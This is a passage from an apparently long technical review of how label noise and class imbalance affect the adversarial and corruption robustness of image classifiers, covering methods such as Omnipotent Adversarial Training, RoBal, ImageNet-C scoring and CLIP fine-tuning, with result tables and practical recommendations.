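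The method also depends on recounting the classes after each correction. In the team's plots, the oracle's class counts were close to the true counts, whether the true classes were nearly balanced or long-tailed.

### What the ablation can and cannot explain

Li and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each one contributes, but they did so only on data with correct labels:

| Training set (CIFAR-10) | Version of the method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
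|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Two networks, no connecting terms | 82.73% | 48.74% |
| Balanced | With connecting terms | 83.15% | 48.80% |
| Balanced | With connecting terms and logit adjustment | 83.49% | 48.49% |
| Ratio 50 | With connecting terms | 63.10% | 29.96% |
| Ratio 50 | With connecting terms and logit adjustment | 74.46% | 31.33% |

The connecting terms made almost no difference to robustness. Much as in the experiments with RoBal, logit adjustment at an imbalance ratio of 50 raised clean accuracy a lot and accuracy under attack only a little.

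The table can't show which step deals with the noise, because every row includes resampling, label correction, the neighbour vote and contrastive learning, and none of the labels are wrong. Karthik and colleagues' results on Clothing1M suggest that contrastive learning matters, because features learned without labels held up best when the classes were very uneven. That experiment measured only clean accuracy, though.

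### How much robustness it recovers

RoBal was the strongest of the other five methods in most CIFAR-10 tests that combined label noise and class imbalance. The next table compares robust accuracy under AutoAttack at each method's best point in training and at the end of training. The ratios are those of the observed labels.

| CIFAR-10 training set | RoBal, best | RoBal, end | Omnipotent, best | Omnipotent, end |
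|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 50, correct labels | 32.0% | 29.2% | 31.3% | 24.6% |
| Ratio 10, 40% symmetric noise | 37.0% | 35.9% | 42.9% | 39.2% |
| Ratio 50, 40% symmetric noise | 30.0% | 29.4% | 37.5% | 32.7% |
| Ratio 50, 60% symmetric noise | 22.0% | 21.2% | 35.6% | 30.2% |
| Ratio 10, 60% asymmetric noise | 33.1% | 29.6% | 37.9% | 33.6% |
| Ratio 50, 60% asymmetric noise | 27.9% | 25.0% | 29.1% | 21.4% |

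Omnipotent Adversarial Training has a clear lead in robust accuracy under symmetric label noise, and an even wider lead in clean accuracy. With an imbalance ratio of 10 and 40% noise, its clean accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 55.1% for RoBal. On CIFAR-100 with the same imbalance and noise, its robust accuracy was 19.9%, compared with 13.4% for SAT, the next best method.

With correct labels, Omnipotent Adversarial Training was still more robust than RoBal in most tests, comparing each method at its best point. On CIFAR-10 it led by about 3 points at an imbalance ratio of 10 and 1.4 at a ratio of 20, while RoBal led by 0.7 at a ratio of 50. On CIFAR-100 it led by about 2 points at all three ratios. Repairing labels adds to its lead, which was 5.9 points at a ratio of 10 and 7.4 at a ratio of 50 on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. At a ratio of 50, however, Omnipotent Adversarial Training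 loses more to robust overfitting than RoBal does, between 5 and 8 points in these tests, despite its soft labels. RoBal's shorter training may explain part of the difference.

Li and colleagues' datasets also favor a method that repairs labels, because they contain hundreds of trucks under other labels that the method can recover. A dataset with only 50 trucks doesn't have these extra examples. Their CIFAR tests include no rare label with a purity as low as 5%.

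At 80% symmetric noise, none of the other methods converged on balanced data, but Omnipotent Adversarial Training reached 42.3% at an imbalance ratio of 10 and 26.6% at a ratio of 50. This is plausible because, with ten classes, 20% of trucks in the full dataset keep their label and about 9% carry each wrong one, so the correct label is still more than twice as common as any other.

Asymmetric noise at 60% is harder, even though fewer labels are wrong, because most birds are then labeled as airplanes. As asymmetric noise rose from 40% to 60% on balanced data, robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 43.1% and clean accuracy from 83.7% to 72.0%. Contrastive learning can still group the birds together, but the group gets the wrong label. No method that uses only the training set can reliably fix this, and Li and colleagues name it as their main limitation.

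The gain was also much smaller on naturally occurring label errors. On 100,000 images from Clothing1M, Omnipotent Adversarial Training reached 38.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 4/255, compared with 36.9% for standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points. Mislabeled product photographs often carry the label of a similar garment, as in asymmetric noise, which may explain the small gain.

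The extra training time is moderate. On one graphics card, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 155 seconds instead of 110. Over 200 epochs, that is about 8.6 hours instead of 6.1.

### Softer treatment of suspect images

A training method can also limit the influence of a suspect label without replacing it. *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (Zhou et al., 2023) gives each training image its own perturbation size and direction, either adversarial, which raises the loss, or anti-adversarial, which lowers it. The paper's theory suggests that combining the two can improve fairness between classes and the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness when labels are noisy or classes are imbalanced.

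A reversed perturbation helps with a wrong label by reducing how much the network learns from it. In a two-class problem with cross-entropy, let $m$ be the score of an image's label minus the score of the other class. The gradient of the loss with respect to $m$ has magnitude $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.88 for an automobile labelled truck with $m = -2$. An attack that lowers $m$ by 1 increases the magnitude to 0.95, while a reversed perturbation that raises $m$ by 1 reduces it to 0.73.

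An unusual but correctly labelled truck might also have $m = -2$. A rule based on loss would reverse its perturbation too, whereas RobustLT would enlarge it because trucks are rare. Choosing between the two methods for this image requires knowing whether its label is right. Zhou and colleagues tested noise and imbalance separately, so their results don't show which method to choose.

ERAT, from *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (2024), addresses a related problem in which both the training images and their labels may be corrupted. It trains on several kinds of perturbation at once. It also selects a class-balanced set of images with trustworthy labels and learns from the rest without their labels. Balanced selection avoids the small-loss rule's bias toward large classes, but it can still select mislabeled images if a small class has too few correct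 labels to fill its share.

RobustLT, MCAT and CGRm are newer than RoBal and do better on long-tailed data, but the experiments described here tested them without added label noise, so their gains can't simply be added to those of label correction.

### What to do in practice

The order of the steps matters, because each correction for class size relies on the labels.

1. **Check the small classes by hand.** A random sample of 100 images per label estimates its purity to within about 10 percentage points. Rare labels have few images, so it is often possible to check all of them. This finds wrong labels that have entered a small class, but not members of that class hidden under larger labels.
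2. **Set aside a clean validation set with every class in it.** The network trained on both faults lost more than half its robustness between its best point and the end of training. Stopping at the right time therefore matters more than most of the differences between methods, and it requires images with reliable labels that are not part of the test set.
3. **Start with logit adjustment and strong augmentation.** This is the simplest combination with good results under AutoAttack. The class counts must come from the same labels that the network trains on.
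4. **Correct the labels if purity is low, then count again.** Omnipotent Adversarial Training is the best-supported choice here for scattered errors. If most images of a class carry the same wrong label, people or a model trained on other data have to supply the right one.
5. **Add larger budgets for small classes last.** RobustLT improved every method that its authors combined it with, but only on correct labels. With a mostly wrong tail label, it would strengthen the training attack on the wrong images.
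6. **Test with AutoAttack and report each class separately.** PGD can credit a rescaled network with 10 points of robustness that it doesn't have, and an average can rise while a rare class stays almost defenceless.

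## Do the effects extend to everyday image corruption and to pretrained models?

Researchers don't yet know whether wrong labels and uneven classes together make a classifier more fragile to blur, fog or compression. They have tested corrupted images, wrong labels and uneven classes, but mostly one at a time. The evidence on pretrained models is better. Pretraining clearly raises accuracy on rare classes, and it sometimes keeps a network from fitting wrong labels. There is little evidence that it protects against altered images unless the pretraining includes attacks.

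### How ImageNet-C scores a classifier

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and a smaller version for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital changes such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so every image has 75 altered versions. Unlike an attack, the benchmark uses the same altered images for every network and measures average performance.

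Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. The benchmark therefore divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption type $c$, the corruption error of a network $f$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better.

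On unaltered images, a ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% and AlexNet 43.5%, so the ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors. Its mean corruption error (mCE), which measures errors on corrupted images relative to AlexNet's, was 76.7%, so it lost part of its advantage when the images were corrupted.

A low mCE may reflect high clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. Suppose fog gives AlexNet an average error of 80% and the ResNet-50 60%. The ResNet-50's corruption error is 75%, but its relative corruption error is $(60-23.9)/(80-43.5)$, or 99%, because fog raises both networks' error by about 36 points. In the real results, relative robustness hardly changed between AlexNet and the ResNets.

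The relative measure matters because wrong labels and uneven classes both lower clean accuracy, so they could raise a network's mCE even if corruption reduced its accuracy no more than it would have with clean, balanced training data. For small classes, the conclusion can also depend on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a share of clean accuracy. If fog lowers accuracy from 95% to 75% on automobiles and from 40% to 25% on trucks, the drop is larger in points for automobiles (20 versus 15) but proportionally larger for trucks (38% versus 21%).

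### Corruption tests after training on faulty data

The most direct evidence about individual classes comes from noise added inside a network. *Orthogonal Uncertainty Representation of Data Manifold for Robust Long-Tailed Learning* (2023) describes a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 200. As noise moved the network's internal features further from where they started, accuracy fell earlier and faster in the tail classes than in the head classes. This is consistent with tail classes having thinner margins. But the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a tail class would lose on foggy photographs, because fog in an image affects every layer of the network and may move the features in other directions.

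Tests on corrupted images have mostly compared training methods. *Rebalanced Siamese Contrastive Mining for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) reports that its method had a lower mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C than balanced softmax (logit adjustment), and that its accuracy fell less as the corruption became more severe. This comparison doesn't measure how much imbalance itself reduces robustness. That would require a balanced training set as a control.

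In *Focal-SAM*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on a long-tailed version of ImageNet with correct labels, then tested it on several kinds of changed images, including ImageNet-C. Their method searches for parameters at which the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly. The search weights class $i$ by $(1-\pi_i)^\gamma$, where $\pi_i$ is the class's share of the training images and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma = 1$ and the standard long-tailed CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, airplanes would get a weight of 0.60 and trucks 0.996. Adding the method to existing ones raised accuracy on the changed images by about 0.5 to 4.3 points. Better training can therefore improve accuracy on changed images when the training data is imbalanced, but these gains don't measure how much harm the imbalance did.

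The evidence on label noise is thinner. *SURE* (2024) evaluates a training recipe separately on long-tailed CIFAR, on two datasets with natural label errors, and on CIFAR-10-C. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) also trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated. It tests this method on CIFAR-10-C and, separately, on training with wrong labels, where the method reduced the average error on CIFAR-10 by 5.6 points. Neither study measures how a network trained on wrong labels performs on corrupted images.

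*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reports a mean corruption error (mCE) of 28.3%, far below the ResNet-50's 76.7%. "Noisy" in the title refers to random disturbances during the training of the student network, not to wrong labels.

Corruption can also cause label noise, since a person may well label a truck in thick fog as an automobile. Islam and colleagues found that when a wrong label is plausible for a corrupted image, networks fit it as easily as a correct one. The losses then no longer form two separate groups, so methods such as DivideMix can't rely on them to tell wrong labels from correct ones.

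None of these studies trained a network on data with both faults and then measured its accuracy on corrupted images. The loss of robustness under attack with noisy, imbalanced data is a poor substitute for that measurement, because robustness to attacks and robustness to corruption don't always improve together. According to *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), ordinary adversarial training can strongly reduce robustness to common corruptions, especially fog and low contrast, although two earlier studies had found gains on smaller images, one with adversarial training and one with a related defence.

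The missing experiment would take little compute because it needs no new training or attacks. Anyone who still has the networks from the adversarial experiments could run them on CIFAR-10-C and report each class's accuracy before and after corruption.

### What pretraining achieved in 2019

A pretrained network first learns from one large dataset. Its users then fine-tune it by training it further, usually briefly, on the dataset they care about. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, tested pretraining against attacks, wrong labels and uneven classes, one at a time. They pretrained wide residual networks on ImageNet images shrunk to 32×32 pixels, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR.

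| Test | No pretraining | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 | 45.8% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 | 24.3% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, error averaged over all levels of label noise | 28.7% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100, error averaged over all levels of label noise | 55.4% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 20, error in all classes | 23.7% | 8.0% |
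| CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 20, error in classes of below-average size | 26.0% | 8.8% |

The gains under attack came from adversarial pretraining followed by five epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. Ordinary pretraining did not make models much more robust. The test also predates AutoAttack, so the reported accuracies under attack may be too high.

In the test with wrong labels, the pretrained networks trained on CIFAR for 10 epochs and the others for 100. A shorter run leaves less time to memorise wrong labels, which probably explains part of the gain from pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the shorter run as an advantage of pretraining, because a network that already has good features needs only a short one.

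ImageNet contains many of the same animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10, so the networks might have learned the CIFAR classes during pretraining. Removing 153 related classes from the pretraining data lowered accuracy under attack by only about 1 point and raised error on the imbalanced data by 2.1 points. The benefit of pretraining therefore came mostly from general visual features.

### Better accuracy on rare classes

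Web images are a messier source of pretraining data than ImageNet. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) counted how often ImageNet's classes appear in several collections of captioned web images and found extreme imbalance in all of them. Yet the number of examples in a class affected accuracy on that class less for CLIP than for ordinary classifiers. "Robust" in the title refers to this weaker effect of class size, not to accuracy on altered images.

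CLIP's training method is part of the explanation. An ordinary ImageNet classifier compares each image with all 1,000 classes at every step, while CLIP matches each image only with the captions in the current batch. In one of the team's datasets, a batch of 1,024 images covered only about 600 classes. When a rare class is the right answer, many of the common classes that would otherwise lower its score are therefore absent.

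Wen and colleagues tested this explanation by giving an ordinary classifier a random subset of the classes to choose from at each training step. Its predictions became much less biased towards common classes, with a bias similar to that of a CLIP model trained on simple captions built from class names. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best. More descriptive captions and more data also reduced CLIP's bias.

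Data from outside the training set matters most when a class is very small. The team cut the tail classes of a dataset of about 450,000 images to a single image each. A CLIP model trained from scratch on this dataset failed on those classes too. It did much better with a text encoder (the part that turns captions into features) already trained on a larger collection. That encoder had learned what the class names mean from other captions, so the model no longer had to learn each class from one image alone.

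*Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* shows that class size in a new dataset has little effect on CLIP before fine-tuning. On the training images of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, CLIP correctly classified 66.8% of images in the largest classes and 60.6% in the smallest. It had used none of the dataset's labels, so it could not have learned their errors or imbalance. The gap must come from how hard the classes are for CLIP. Wen and colleagues found that even large CLIP models fail on some classes, mainly because they confuse them with a few similar ones.

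### Pretrained networks can still fit wrong labels

The clearest evidence that pretraining can reduce how much a network fits wrong labels comes from features learned without labels. Karthik and colleagues first trained a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. They then froze the network and trained only a small set of layers on top, using logit adjustment and a loss that gives hard images less weight. Wrong labels could affect these top layers but not the features below them.

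On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10 and 60% label noise, self-supervised pretraining gave 24 points more accuracy than training from scratch with the same losses. It gave no advantage with correct labels, so most of the benefit must come from resisting the wrong labels, not simply from better features. On balanced CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, however, the method reached only 90.1–92.0%, depending on the form of self-supervised training, while DivideMix reached 95.7%.

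If fine-tuning is free to change the features, a pretrained network can learn wrong labels after all. *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* tries to prevent this by consulting an unchanged copy of CLIP. For each batch, the method counts how often CLIP's answers match the observed labels. If they match often, it trains on the labels as usual. Otherwise it mixes the two sources, and the target probability for class $c$ becomes

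$$a\,p_c^{\text{observed}} + (1-a)\,p_c^{\text{CLIP}}$$

where $a$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that averages 0.5.

If an automobile is mislabeled as a truck and CLIP gives it probabilities of 80% for automobile and 5% for truck, the target at $a = 0.5$ is 52.5% truck and 40% automobile. The text guidance reduces the weight on the wrong label, but on average that label still has the highest probability in the target.

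These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 100 and a noise rate of 60%. CLIP without any fine-tuning reached 87.2%.

| Where the wrong labels go | Ordinary fine-tuning | With text guidance | Logit adjustment | Logit adjustment with text guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly to all classes | 87.1% | 91.5% | 91.7% | 94.2% |
| To classes in proportion to size | 71.4% | 83.7% | 85.9% | 88.2% |
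| To one other class | 22.4% | 52.5% | 63.1% | 74.7% |

When the wrong labels were spread evenly, fine-tuning with either text guidance or logit adjustment beat the original CLIP. When they were distributed according to class size, only the combination of the two beat it, by 1 point. When each class's wrong labels all went to one other class, every version of fine-tuning made CLIP worse, which shows that enough consistent errors can undo the benefit of pretraining. At a 60% noise rate, that wrong label is more common than the right one, and the 22.4% suggests that ordinary fine-tuning learned it for most images.

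Text guidance also helped with natural label errors. On a long-tailed set of ImageNet-style web images at the same ratio and noise rate, it raised accuracy from 77.6% to 80.6% with logit adjustment. CLIP without fine-tuning scored 77.1%. Fine-tuning on such data may add little or do harm, so anyone planning it should first measure the original model on a small set of images with checked labels.

### Suppressing memorisation instead

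Another way to keep a network from fitting wrong labels is to stop it from storing details of individual images. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ImageNet and a vision transformer trained from scratch, so their results don't show the effect of pretraining.

They gave every training image one of 100,000 random labels and added an output layer trained to predict that label. The label is unrelated to what the image shows, so the layer can predict it only if the network's features identify the individual image. By the end of ordinary training, the layer predicted about 70% of the labels correctly. They then penalised the network for producing features that made these predictions possible.

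When 10% of the class labels were wrong, the penalty worked as intended. The network fitted fewer of the wrong labels, still fitted most of the correct ones, and became more accurate on test images. But on long-tailed ImageNet, the penalty strength that had worked best against wrong labels left the network unable to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Feldman's theory predicts this failure when a network is kept from memorising. The same trade-off doesn't apply to a pretrained model, because it already has information about rare classes from its pretraining data.

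The random-label test doesn't measure memorisation as Feldman defined it. On CIFAR-100, the two scores for individual images correlated at only 0.08. Feldman's score is low for any image whose label a network could infer from similar images, even if the network has stored the image's details.

### Little evidence of robustness to altered images

Becker and colleagues also used altered images to test networks trained on the standard version of ImageNet. The penalty raised accuracy from 25.1% to 26.2% on images with added Gaussian noise, and from 16.6% to 18.0% under PGD at a budget of 1/255. Clean accuracy also rose by 1.5 points, so these gains may only reflect a general improvement in accuracy.

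For pretrained models, the closest evidence concerns wrong labels in the pretraining data. In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) pretrained networks on ImageNet with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random, and CLIP models on web images with up to 30% of the captions swapped. They then fine-tuned the networks on other datasets.

Noise of 5% or 10% in the pretraining data slightly improved accuracy when the test images resembled those used for fine-tuning. When they differed, for example sketches after fine-tuning on photographs, even 5% noise reduced accuracy, which fell steadily as the noise increased. Updating all the parameters during fine-tuning reduced the damage, leaving little difference between clean and noisy pretraining for a ResNet-50 but a clear gap for a larger vision transformer.

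The team traced the effect to the shape of the feature space. A set of features has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly the features vary in each direction. The team measured how far the largest value dominates by

$$-\log\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

The measure is the negative natural log of the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. It is 0.51 for singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and 0.92 for 4, 2, 2 and 2. More noise in pretraining raised this number, and accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image fell as it rose. The features had spread into more directions, probably to accommodate the wrong labels. This correlation doesn't prove that the spread caused the drop in accuracy.

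Sketches are a different kind of picture from slightly altered photographs, and these tests did not include ImageNet-C or attacks within a perturbation budget. They still suggest that noisy pretraining data can harm a model in ways that ordinary test accuracy doesn't show.

The 2019 experiments are therefore the main evidence that pretraining protects against attacks, but they used adversarial pretraining on balanced data with no added label noise. None of the studies described here fine-tuned a pretrained network on data with both label noise and class imbalance and then attacked it or tested it on ImageNet-C. High accuracy on clean images can't replace such a test, because ordinary training in the 2019 experiments reached 96.0% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack.
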